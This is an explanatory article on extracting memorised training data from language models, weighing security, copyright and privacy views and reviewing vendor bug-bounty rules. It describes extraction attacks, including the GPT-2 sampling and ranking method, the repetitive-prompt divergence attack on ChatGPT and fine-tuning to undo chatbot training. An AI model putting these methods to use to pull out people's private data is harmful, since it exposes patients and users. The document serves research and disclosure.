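# Is extracting training data from a language model a security breach or a copyright problem?

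## What extraction is and what would make it a security breach

Training-data extraction means deliberately making a language model output text that it memorised during training, word for word or nearly so. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on enormous collections of web pages, books and computer code, and users can get some of that text back out of the finished model. Security researchers studied this early on as a form of attack. Authors, music publishers and newspapers now sue over it. Hospitals, firms and data protection authorities worry that the extracted text may contain somebody's phone number or medical history.

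### How a model produces text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The finished model takes some text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses the example "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

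Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, apart from small hardware effects. Many systems instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different output on every run.

The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it, so small differences compound. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the passage about 60% of the time. If every token has a probability of 0.5, which is still a confident guess, the chance is below one in a quadrillion.

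Memorised text looks like the 0.99 case. Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. One token was always far more probable than any other, and the output was the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Prompted with a short snippet from that opening, the same model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, which lucky guessing could not plausibly produce. The copy was a 99.2% match with the original, and most of the differences were in formatting and American spelling.

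When tested on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was also in its training data, Llama wrote a passable imitation that named characters who did not appear in the prompt, but it did not reproduce the book. So a model can learn facts about a text without memorising its wording, and a book's presence in the training data does not show that anyone can extract it.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

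A model has memorised a stretch of training text when its weights encode the text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Nobody can locate the passage in the weights as they could a file on a disk, so researchers mostly study memorisation by looking at outputs. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorised text. Regurgitation is the output of memorised text whether or not the user wanted it, as when someone asks for help with a story and receives a paragraph from somebody else's. Accidental regurgitation is the kind most ordinary users would encounter, but Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have seldom studied how often it happens.

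There is no single standard for how closely a model's output must match its training data to count as memorised. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), Google's technical report on its Gemma 3 models counts a token-for-token match as exact memorisation and a match within 10% edit distance as approximate memorisation. Edit distance measures how many changes it takes to turn one text into the other.

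A match between a model's output and its training data also doesn't prove by itself that the model memorized the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, start with a deliberately trivial example. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence from its training data will do so, but it will also repeat a sentence written this morning. More serious methods can fail in the same way. One published technique searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and it succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got it to work equally well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

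Their remedy is a matched comparison. The researcher runs the same procedure on training passages and on similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and claims memorisation only where the probability is too high for the text's predictability alone to explain. By this test, short passages are weak evidence of memorisation. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, reproduced ten-token endings it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

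Llama 3.1 70B gives some 50-token passages from books a probability that is tiny but still far too high for text outside its training data. The threshold for inferring memorisation varies by book, from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. At a million attempts a second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 30 million years to appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable" for text that a model has demonstrably memorised and will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries. A passage that takes 30 million years to appear might matter to a lawyer asking what the weights contain, but it is unlikely to concern a security engineer.

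Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Llama, and run it with any decoding rule they like. But a production model, which a company offers to the public as a service, usually comes with refusals and filters. These may also keep users from seeing a passage that the weights encode.

### Why some passages stick

Repetition is the best-understood cause of memorization. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) gives the example of a model that would normally continue "Mary had a little" with "lamb". If a training document repeats "Mary had a little wombat" often enough, the model may predict "wombat" instead.

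In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this under controlled conditions. They trained pairs of models on the same English corpus, but for one model in each pair they inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, randomly choosing whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Models memorised texts more strongly when they were repeated more often. The same number of repeats had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than usual.

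Removing duplicates from the training data helps for the same reason. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which models generated ten times as many memorised tokens when trained on data that still contained duplicates.

Model size is the other main cause of memorisation. In the Hubble experiments, the model with 8 billion weights memorised texts after fewer repeats than the model with 1 billion. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, uses a control to argue that larger models are not simply better at guessing. When he and his colleagues gave the same passages to models trained on different data, the larger models reproduced no more of them than the smaller ones.

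The objection still partly holds for short strings, though. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that larger models memorise more but also guess more, and that guessing accounts for a growing share of what they reproduce. Up to 90% of the apparent extractions of four-token names did not count as memorisation once the metric allowed for predictability. Better models also don't always memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that OLMo 3 has a lower memorisation rate than its predecessor, OLMo 2, at the same sizes.

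### Three views of the same output

Security researchers tend to see extraction as a flaw that an attacker can exploit. They begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and money they have, what they want and who is harmed. In the Hubble privacy tests, for instance, the attacker can send any prompt and see the probability of each possible next token, but cannot inspect the weights. Xiong and colleagues call memorisation a "critical vulnerability", and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists reconstructing training data among the privacy attacks in its catalogue of attacks on AI. Carlini, who led several of the early extraction papers, explains the motive with an example. If a hospital trained a model on patient data and released it, an attacker could query the model for a particular patient's details. With that risk in mind, he and his colleagues look for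 the worst case, prompt the model adversarially, and stop once they have shown that a leak is possible, so their counts are minimums.

Rights holders and their lawyers see extraction as an intellectual-property matter. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) Most of the suits challenge the training itself, but a growing number concern outputs that match or resemble a protected work. Copyright limits who may copy a text even when it is publicly on sale, and a copy can infringe without being identical. Some also argue that the model is itself a copy, whether or not it ever outputs the text.

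Security researchers and copyright lawyers look for different things in extracted text. Carlini says an attacker wants someone's credit card number and has no interest in a poem. Almost everything he and his colleagues extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears all over the web. Extracting it was enough to warn hospitals against training models on sensitive records, but the text is of little use to a novelist's lawyer.

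Data protection authorities, hospitals and firms worry about privacy and confidentiality, which overlap but are not the same. Confidential data is information whose holder keeps it from the public, such as a trade secret. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it can be public. Wei and colleagues point out that people still have some expectation of privacy in public information when a company repurposes it for training, and that European law gives them rights to see, correct and erase their personal data. A data protection authority can therefore object to a model that outputs a phone number even if there was no attack.

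### What would make it a breach

The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, written for federal agencies but close to common usage, divides information security into three parts: integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys the information), availability (those who need the information can get it in time), and confidentiality, defined as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Extraction leaves the weights unchanged and the service running, so only confidentiality is at issue. Here, a security breach means access to protected information, or disclosure of it, without authority and through a failure of the measures protecting it.

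One test for a security breach is whether the information was secret, since nobody can break a restriction that doesn't exist. Much of what models memorise comes from pages that anyone can read. Specialists in AI security often use a broader definition. In a presentation on NIST's work, Vassilev sorts attacks on AI by whether they disrupt the system, make it give wrong outputs or compromise privacy, and the privacy category includes learning about the training data. Under this scheme, extraction can count as an attack even if the data was not secret.

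Whether extraction is a security breach depends partly on whether the access was unauthorised. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot has permission to use it, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs nobody's permission for each prompt. On a narrow reading, neither has gained unauthorised access. But the U.S. Code also counts a violation of "acceptable use policies" as a security incident, and the *Privacy Breach* entry in NIST's glossary covers an authorised user who accesses data for an unauthorised purpose. A paying customer who breaks the terms of service could fall under either. Permission to use a system is also different from permission to see what it holds. Under the health-data definition in NIST's *confidentiality* entry, the test is whether information reaches "unauthorized persons or processes".

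Whether extraction is a security breach depends partly on whether the model revealed anything the extractor could not get elsewhere. Sometimes the text was in the prompt, was easy to guess, or can be found with one search. The extractor's success can also depend heavily on what they already know. When a Hubble biography was repeated 16 times in the smaller corpus, an attacker who knew most of the facts about a person could infer a missing one with close to 100% accuracy, while an attacker who had only the name did much worse. In an essay on the privacy risks of language models, Anderson answers the common argument that repeating public text does no harm by citing the right to be forgotten. This reply has some force, because a website can take a page down while a model trained on it keeps reproducing the contents.

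The company that runs a system is among the victims of an ordinary break-in, but it may lose nothing when someone extracts training data from its model. The person with a grievance may instead be an author or a patient who has never used the model. Who is harmed affects who may complain of a leak. It also affects how seriously anyone should take the leak, since the U.S. Code tells agencies to match their protections to the likely harm.

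### Five passages

Suppose a user extracts each of the following from a model.

- A standard software licence. It sits in a vast number of public code files, which is why models memorise it so readily, and its authors wrote it for other people to copy.
- A page of a novel in copyright. Anyone can buy the book or borrow it from a library, but the right to reproduce it belongs to the author or publisher.
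- A private person's phone number from an old web page. It was public once, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did output such a number along with its owner's name and address. The page may since have gone, and the owner may never have known that it existed.
- A working password that a programmer left in public code. Anyone who found the file could have read it. Its value lies in what it unlocks, and unlike the other four it becomes worthless the moment somebody changes it.
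- A patient note that a hospital used to adapt a model, by training an existing model further on its own records. The note was never on the web, and the patient gave the information to a doctor. For anyone outside the hospital, the model may be the only way to reach it.

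## GPT-2 and ChatGPT: extraction studied as an attack on privacy

The security view of extraction developed from work on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by current standards. Many people then thought that large language models would hardly leak their training data, because they associated leaks with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new text. GPT-2 barely overfitted, as on average it predicted its training text only slightly better than other text of the same kind. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues looked for exceptions that this average could hide, namely passages that the model predicted abnormally well.

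### Searching GPT-2 for memorised text

Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send GPT-2 any text and see the probability of each possible next token, but cannot inspect the weights. The attacker tries to extract any memorised text rather than target a particular person. They considered an extraction more serious when fewer training documents contained the text, because memorising a string from one web page is harder to justify than memorising a licence that appears on thousands.

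The researchers chose GPT-2 partly to avoid doing harm. Anyone could download the model, and its training text came from public web pages, so nothing they extracted would be secret. But OpenAI had never released the collected text, so they couldn't cheat by consulting it. Carlini explained at the time that extraction could do the most harm when a model is public and its training data is not, and that this was a reason not to experiment on such a model.

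The researchers first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For a third of them, they gave the model no prompt. For another third, they made its choice of the first tokens more random so that it would produce less common text. For the rest, they prompted it with five to ten tokens from ordinary web pages, which produced the most memorised text.

They then ranked the samples by signs of memorisation. The simplest sign is low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

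perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. If every token had a probability of 0.99, it would be about 1.01.

Perplexity alone worked poorly, because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to text that is useless to an attacker, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over. So the researchers compared GPT-2 with a smaller version of itself, which can memorise less, and with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. They looked for text that GPT-2 predicted well but that the smaller model predicted badly or zlib could barely compress. Zlib shrinks a repeated phrase to almost nothing but can do little with a random serial number. If GPT-2 predicts that serial number with confidence, the number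 was probably in its training data.

Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 high-ranking samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web by hand for all 1,800 samples, and OpenAI checked the samples against the original training data. They identified 604, about a third, as memorised. With the best combination, the share was 67%.

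Most of the 604 memorised samples were harmless text such as news headlines, error logs, licences and lists of countries. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. Since one sample can fall into both groups, at most 78 of the 604, or 13%, held such a name or contact details. That percentage is a share of the memorised text the researchers found, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user of GPT-2 would have seen somebody's phone number.

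GPT-2 produced one person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number together. The person had posted them as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argued that this was still a privacy problem, because the model could repeat the details to somebody who had asked about something else. They got the person's permission before publishing a partly masked version. In another output, GPT-2 combined two pieces of memorised text and falsely attributed a real murder to a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting. It also reproduced material that had since disappeared from its original pages.

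The researchers found that GPT-2 had memorised strings that appeared in only one training document, though those documents often repeated the string many times. In the nine random-looking examples they listed, the string occurred between 10 and 311 times. They also found a web page that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times, and used it as a natural experiment. The largest GPT-2 produced every link they tested that occurred 33 times or more, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. A smaller version produced about half of the links that the largest one did, and the smallest produced none.

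### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

Those links were a small sample from one odd page. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the same effects properly in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of models with a public training set. They gave the model passages from that set without the last 50 tokens and checked whether it produced those tokens exactly.

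A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights completed 40% of them. GPT-2, at a similar size but with different training data, completed 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases that a model could guess. Repetition again raised the rate steadily. The models did reproduce text that occurred only a few times, but rarely.

The new finding was that longer prompts brought out more memorised text. Given 50 tokens of the original passage, the largest model completed 33% of the passages, and given 450 tokens it completed 65%. The researchers had oversampled repeated text, so these are not shares of the whole training set, for which they estimated at least 1%. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effect of prompt length in multilingual models, with a few exceptions. Larger models also generally memorised more, though the largest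 model in one family memorised less than a smaller one.

The length of the prompt an attack requires greatly affects who can carry it out. Someone who needs 450 tokens of a document to get the next 50 must already have most of it. A newspaper testing for its own articles or a developer auditing its own model has the text, but a thief usually doesn't. Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could make extraction harder by limiting prompt length, but warned that an auditor who uses short prompts will miss much of what a model has memorised.

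### ChatGPT

Unlike GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, ChatGPT is a chatbot. After the main training, companies train chatbots further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) called this process alignment and tested whether it prevented the extraction of training data from ChatGPT, using the model GPT-3.5 Turbo.

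At first, ChatGPT seemed to reveal little of its training data. Researchers prompted it with random scraps of Wikipedia, a method that had worked on other models, and only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a memorised passage. The figure was 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not turned into a chatbot. The researchers then found that when they gave ChatGPT a certain kind of repetitive task, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some of it was training data, at about 150 times the earlier rate. They suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents in training, so the model started afresh as if there had been no conversation.

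Because OpenAI does not publish its training data, the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte stand-in and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's outputs. They chose that length by comparing the collections with news articles written later, where they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubling the figure. The test misses near-copies and anything outside the four collections. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, but the stand-in had contained only 70.

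Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees. The published version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, a bitcoin address and a lot of JavaScript. The 2023 version also estimates that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but this assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new text much as GPT-Neo had.

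The two versions also differ on personal details. In 2023 the researchers reported that 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, including names, birthdays, street addresses and social media accounts. In 2025 they counted only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. Both figures are shares of what ChatGPT produced after the attack had disrupted its normal behaviour, so they don't show how often its ordinary answers contained personal information.

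The researchers handled the problem as they would a software flaw. They discovered it on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and gave the company 90 days before they published. This is coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security. They called the problem a vulnerability and thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate it.

ChatGPT soon began to flag the request as a breach of OpenAI's rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* notes that the terms forbade "automated or programmatic" extraction of data, not the request itself. So someone who used a script to send the request thousands of times may have broken the rules, but someone who typed it once probably had not. By early August 2023, several people had come across the behaviour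 without realising that the text was training data. If a breach requires unauthorised access, it is hard to say that they committed one.

Nasr and colleagues report that OpenAI has patched this attack, but blocking a request does not remove memorised text from the weights. They also tested ChatGPT on 1,000 passages that they had already extracted from it. When they gave it the beginning of each passage in the normal way, it produced the next 50 tokens only 3.5% of the time, while the sibling model did so 75% of the time. A developer who had run this standard memorisation test on the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little.

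### Newer models

The original attack failed on GPT-4, and on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro it produced text from just 23 training documents, for $113. Nasr and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, the service through which customers train a company's model further on their own examples. After they used it to undo the chatbot training, about 24% of GPT-3.5's outputs and about 20% of GPT-4's contained memorised text. They could also target a particular document. Given the opening of an excerpt from a published book, the altered GPT-3.5 continued it exactly for at least 50 tokens in about 4% of cases.

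This threat model differs from the one in the GPT-2 study. The attacker is now a paying customer using a feature the company sells, and the company could stop the attack only by changing that feature. With open-weight models, there is no service to change. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) worked on such models directly and extracted memorised text at rates of up to 18.8% from the chat version of Llama 3 70B and 10.6% from that of Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier fine-tuning method achieved 2.8% and 1.0%, respectively.

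These percentages don't show which models have memorised more, because each depends on the attack, the researchers' access to the model and the collection of text used for checking. The rates haven't always risen over time either, as OLMo 3 had a lower one in 2026. Since 2020, researchers who look for memorised text in a large model have found some, and chatbot training has made that text harder to extract without removing it. By 2026 researchers were also trying to recover whole books from commercial chatbots.

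### Would private text leak too?

In March 2025 Carlini wrote his essay for "a hypothetical lawyer" because both sides in copyright cases had been citing these studies. Some people had taken the 604 passages from GPT-2 as the total that a model memorises out of billions of examples. Carlini replied that he and his colleagues had stopped at 604 because checking by hand was slow and one proven leak was enough to make the point about privacy. Programmers who sued over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, erred in the other direction by quoting the finding that bigger models memorise more, although the study had not tested Copilot as sold or measured copying of their code. Carlini agreed with the judge, who was not persuaded.

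His figures mislead lawyers in two ways. They are worst cases, so they overstate what most people will see, and they are lower bounds, so they understate what the model has memorised. A security engineer can accept this, because a leak still matters if it takes a peculiar prompt, and an attacker who wants card numbers or medical histories will type one. But a court asking how often a chatbot copies novels needs a different experiment.

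Carlini describes the ChatGPT output as almost all boilerplate. This is compatible with 9.5% of outputs containing phone numbers or email addresses, because boilerplate often includes contact details, for example at the foot of a company's web page. He thinks the dullness of the text doesn't weaken his warning. ChatGPT output boilerplate because its training data was full of it, and a model trained on medical records would output medical records.

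An obvious gap in this argument is that boilerplate may leak because it is repeated so often. A standard licence appears in thousands of files, whereas a patient's note may appear once, and Carlini's own work with GPT-Neo showed that models rarely reproduce text that occurs only a few times. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), adds support for this objection. It reports that, under careful conditions, existing tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data do no better than chance on text from the model's main training, largely because the model usually sees each item only once.

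The extracted text was dull partly because of how Nasr and colleagues checked their results. They counted a passage only if it appeared in public collections of web text, so they could not have confirmed a private document even if ChatGPT had produced one. The check also favored common text, because text that occurs all over the web was more likely to be in those collections.

Private documents can repeat text too. A patient's name and hospital number, for example, may appear at the top of every page in a file. GPT-2 memorised a random string of 87 characters that appeared ten times, all in one document, and it could not detect whether anyone regarded that document as private.

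Private records also tend to enter a model through fine-tuning. A hospital is unlikely to scatter its notes through trillions of tokens of web text and would more probably fine-tune an existing model on them. Du and colleagues report that tests that fail on the main training data work much better on fine-tuned models, because the datasets are smaller and training often goes through them several times. The Hubble experiments are consistent with this, since a given number of repeats had more effect in a smaller corpus and the models best retained the data they were trained on last.

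Carlini is right that a leak of public text shows private text could leak. These models learn a secret the same way they learn the text of a licence, and chatbot training did not reliably stop them from revealing either. But a hospital can't use the ChatGPT figures to estimate how much of its data would leak. That requires testing a model trained on similar records and counting how often each record was repeated in the training data.

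An attacker would also have trouble telling memorised text from invented text. Nasr and colleagues could recognise memorised passages because they had nine terabytes of text to compare them with. Someone who extracts what looks like a patient's note has nothing to compare it with, and the model may have made it up. The ranking methods from the GPT-2 study help only somewhat. When Nasr and colleagues applied one of them to ChatGPT's output, a little over 30% of the passages it picked out were on the web. That may be good enough for a thief trying out stolen passwords, who finds out at once which ones work, but it is much less useful to a blackmailer.

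### Whether researchers study memorisation too much

Other privacy researchers think this work gets too much attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, count regurgitation as one of five ways language models expose people. Companies may also keep, share or lose users' chats. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, may pass on documents they can read. Models can infer where someone lives from an ordinary-looking photo. They can also gather scattered public facts about a person in minutes. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

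Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either memorisation or cryptographic protection for chats, and less than 8% with agents, inference and the gathering of public facts. The 92% figure combines two subjects, so it doesn't give the share on memorisation alone, and a count of papers doesn't measure how much harm each problem does.

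Their list of incidents is more persuasive, and it gives them the better case on harm done so far. Public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details turned up on criminal markets. The ChatGPT study recovered about 27,000 passages, all of which were already on the web. Du and colleagues also think that researchers have neglected the risks that arise when companies build models into larger systems.

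The best reply is that the other leaks supply private text that can later be extracted from a model. Mireshghallah and Li describe how AI companies came to train on their users' conversations. Anthropic, which had promised not to do so without permission, changed its policy in September 2025 and now uses consumers' chats unless they opt out. OpenAI and Google also train on free users' chats by default. A chat about a divorce or a diagnosis is the sort of text that the GPT-2 researchers avoided for ethical reasons, and it may now be in the training data of models that anyone can query. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge this risk, since their table lists users' conversations among the things a model may regurgitate.

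Memorisation is also harder to undo. A company can disable a public link or reset a stolen password within hours, but it may have to retrain a model to remove one conversation. If the weights are already public, it cannot recall the copies. Most of the incidents on the critics' list happened before much private conversation had gone into training, so they are a poor guide to how much memorisation will matter later.

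## How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI rate extraction reports

When Nasr and colleagues reported their attack on ChatGPT, OpenAI had to decide how serious it was and what to do about it. Large software companies make such decisions under published rules. Many run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report certain kinds of flaw. If a flaw is "in scope", meaning the company has agreed to consider flaws of that kind, staff rate its severity, which determines how fast engineers fix it and whether the finder gets paid. The company doesn't pay for flaws that are out of scope.

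In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 40% ran a bounty, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI. Few took a position on attacks that steal a model; nine accepted reports of them and one refused. Four accepted reports of data leakage and two refused. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and eight refused. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies welcome reports of model theft because their own intellectual property is at risk.

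### Google

Google published its criteria for AI reports in October 2023. Extraction is in scope if it recovers training data that would "leak sensitive, non-public information", and out of scope if the information is "nonsensitive/public". Google mistakenly gives membership inference as another name for training-data extraction. Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in the training data, which an attacker can do without making the model output the text.

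These criteria don't clearly address information that is both sensitive and public. A private person's phone number may be sensitive, but a report about it would probably fail if the number came from a public web page.

Google also excludes reports that a product has returned content that appears to be under copyright. It sends them to a separate channel for complaints about content, including false statements and jailbreaks, so an author who reports that a chatbot has reproduced their book gets no severity rating and no reward. Stealing Google's own intellectual property by extracting the exact weights of a confidential model is in scope, however, and Google says protecting such assets is a high priority. The distinction is defensible, since Google keeps those weights secret while a publisher wants people to read its novels.

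Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards between $100 and $13,337 for reports that qualified, depending on the attack's probability and impact. Impact includes privacy violations and the number of users at risk. Probability depends partly on what the attacker needs beforehand, so an attack that requires most of a document to extract the rest would presumably earn less.

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate reward programme, announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The highest basic reward is $20,000, for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Reports of sensitive data theft can earn up to $15,000. Reports of model theft can earn at most $5,000 (Expert Insights, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts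 Up To $30,000*), so Google now offers less for reports about its own secrets than for reports about other people's. Reporters must verify their findings and show a clear threat (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). The programme still excludes copyright complaints (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

None of these accounts lists training data as a separate category. SecurityWeek describes leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, which fits a stolen email better than a memorised document about someone who may never have used Google's products. A patient note could still count as sensitive data, but the 2023 wording covered it more clearly.

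Google paused its bounty for open-source software in October 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the company blamed a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and expects to give an update in early 2027. The AI programme is separate, and Google encouraged researchers to use its other bounties in the meantime.

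### Microsoft

Microsoft accepts reports about all kinds of training data but grades them by how confidential the data is. Its earlier guidance, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), was narrower and described the threat as the reconstruction of private training data that the attacker had no access to. In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a new scheme and listed several ways to infer facts about training data, but did not mention reconstruction. Reconstruction has its own row in the current table.

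Microsoft rates reports as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. It rates the reconstruction of training records Important if the data is Confidential or Highly Confidential, Moderate if it is General, and Low if it is Public. An attack counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. If someone extracts a convincing patient note but cannot tell whether it came from the training data, Microsoft might therefore not rate the report at all.

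Microsoft takes the data classes from its rules for online services. It gives customer data and software tokens as examples of Highly Confidential data, and unpublished source code as an example of Confidential data. General data is business data "not meant for public consumption", and Public data, such as open-source code, is "designed for public consumption".

The table below rates the five passages introduced earlier. The ratings are inferences from these definitions, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

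| Passage | Class of data | Microsoft's rating | Google's 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Public | Low | Out of scope |
| Page of a novel | Public | Low | Out of scope |
| Phone number from an old web page | Public or General | Low or Moderate | Probably out of scope |
| Working password in public code | Public or Highly Confidential | Low or Important | Unclear |
| Patient note | Highly Confidential | Important | In scope |

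The licence and the novel get the same rating, although the licence's author invites copying and the novel's author forbids it. Microsoft's table has no column for copyright or ownership of the text. It also has no column for quantity, so extracting the whole novel would still be rated Low.

The phone number is harder to classify because Microsoft's classes describe business data. It is Public if its owner posted it to attract customers, but "designed for public consumption" would not fairly describe a number that somebody else posted. In its rules for online services, Microsoft rates the leak of a username or email address through an external interface as Moderate, which suggests a similar rating for the phone number.

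A password in public code fits two classes. It resembles a software token, which is Highly Confidential, but open-source code is Public. A similar case suggests that Microsoft might choose the lower rating. In 2024 researchers at Lasso Security found that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, could return code from pages on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, after their owners had made them private. Copilot was fetching copies that Microsoft's search engine had saved, rather than reproducing memorised text. Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the researchers recovered material from 20,580 such projects, including more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. Microsoft rated the problem low severity despite the live keys, citing its "low impact", though it blocked public access to the saved copies within two weeks.

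Microsoft would rate extraction of the patient note Important, assuming it treats a hospital's records as customer data. It gives the theft of a confidential model a higher rating, Critical. One reason Marshall and colleagues give for taking model theft seriously is that someone with a copy of a model can use it to learn about the training data. That doesn't explain why Microsoft would rate exposure of the same patient note Critical if a missing access control let another customer read it. Extraction is less certain than opening a file, but Microsoft already ignores attacks that aren't accurate enough, so uncertainty shouldn't also lower the rating of those that are.

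The difference between Important and Critical may matter little in practice, since Microsoft says it prioritises both. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, rates some attacks that steal users' data from a model as only Moderate.

### OpenAI

OpenAI opened a second bounty in March 2026, for safety and abuse problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and of flaws that expose its other proprietary information. The bounty does not list extracting anyone else's text.

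OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, for example those that only return information "easily findable via search engines". A jailbreak that returns a software licence falls under this exclusion. A page from the middle of a novel may be harder to find, but whoever reported it would still need to show an effect on safety or potential for abuse.

Flaws outside OpenAI's listed categories may qualify case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An extracted patient note would meet the first condition if OpenAI counts harm to a patient who has never used ChatGPT. The second condition is harder to meet because a filter would leave the note in the model's weights. OpenAI applies neither condition to leaks of its own proprietary information.

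The note might have a better chance of being accepted under OpenAI's older security bounty, which covers reports of users reaching data beyond their permissions. This again raises the question of whether permission to use a model includes permission to see everything it has memorised.

### The NIST, OWASP and MITRE lists

Security organisations also publish general lists of attacks on AI, some of which treat extraction more broadly than the companies do. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST catalogue (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes "data extraction" as a privacy compromise. The category covers personal details in training data, documents that a model consults while answering, and a developer's hidden instructions to the model. Microsoft puts extraction of those instructions out of scope, whatever they contain.

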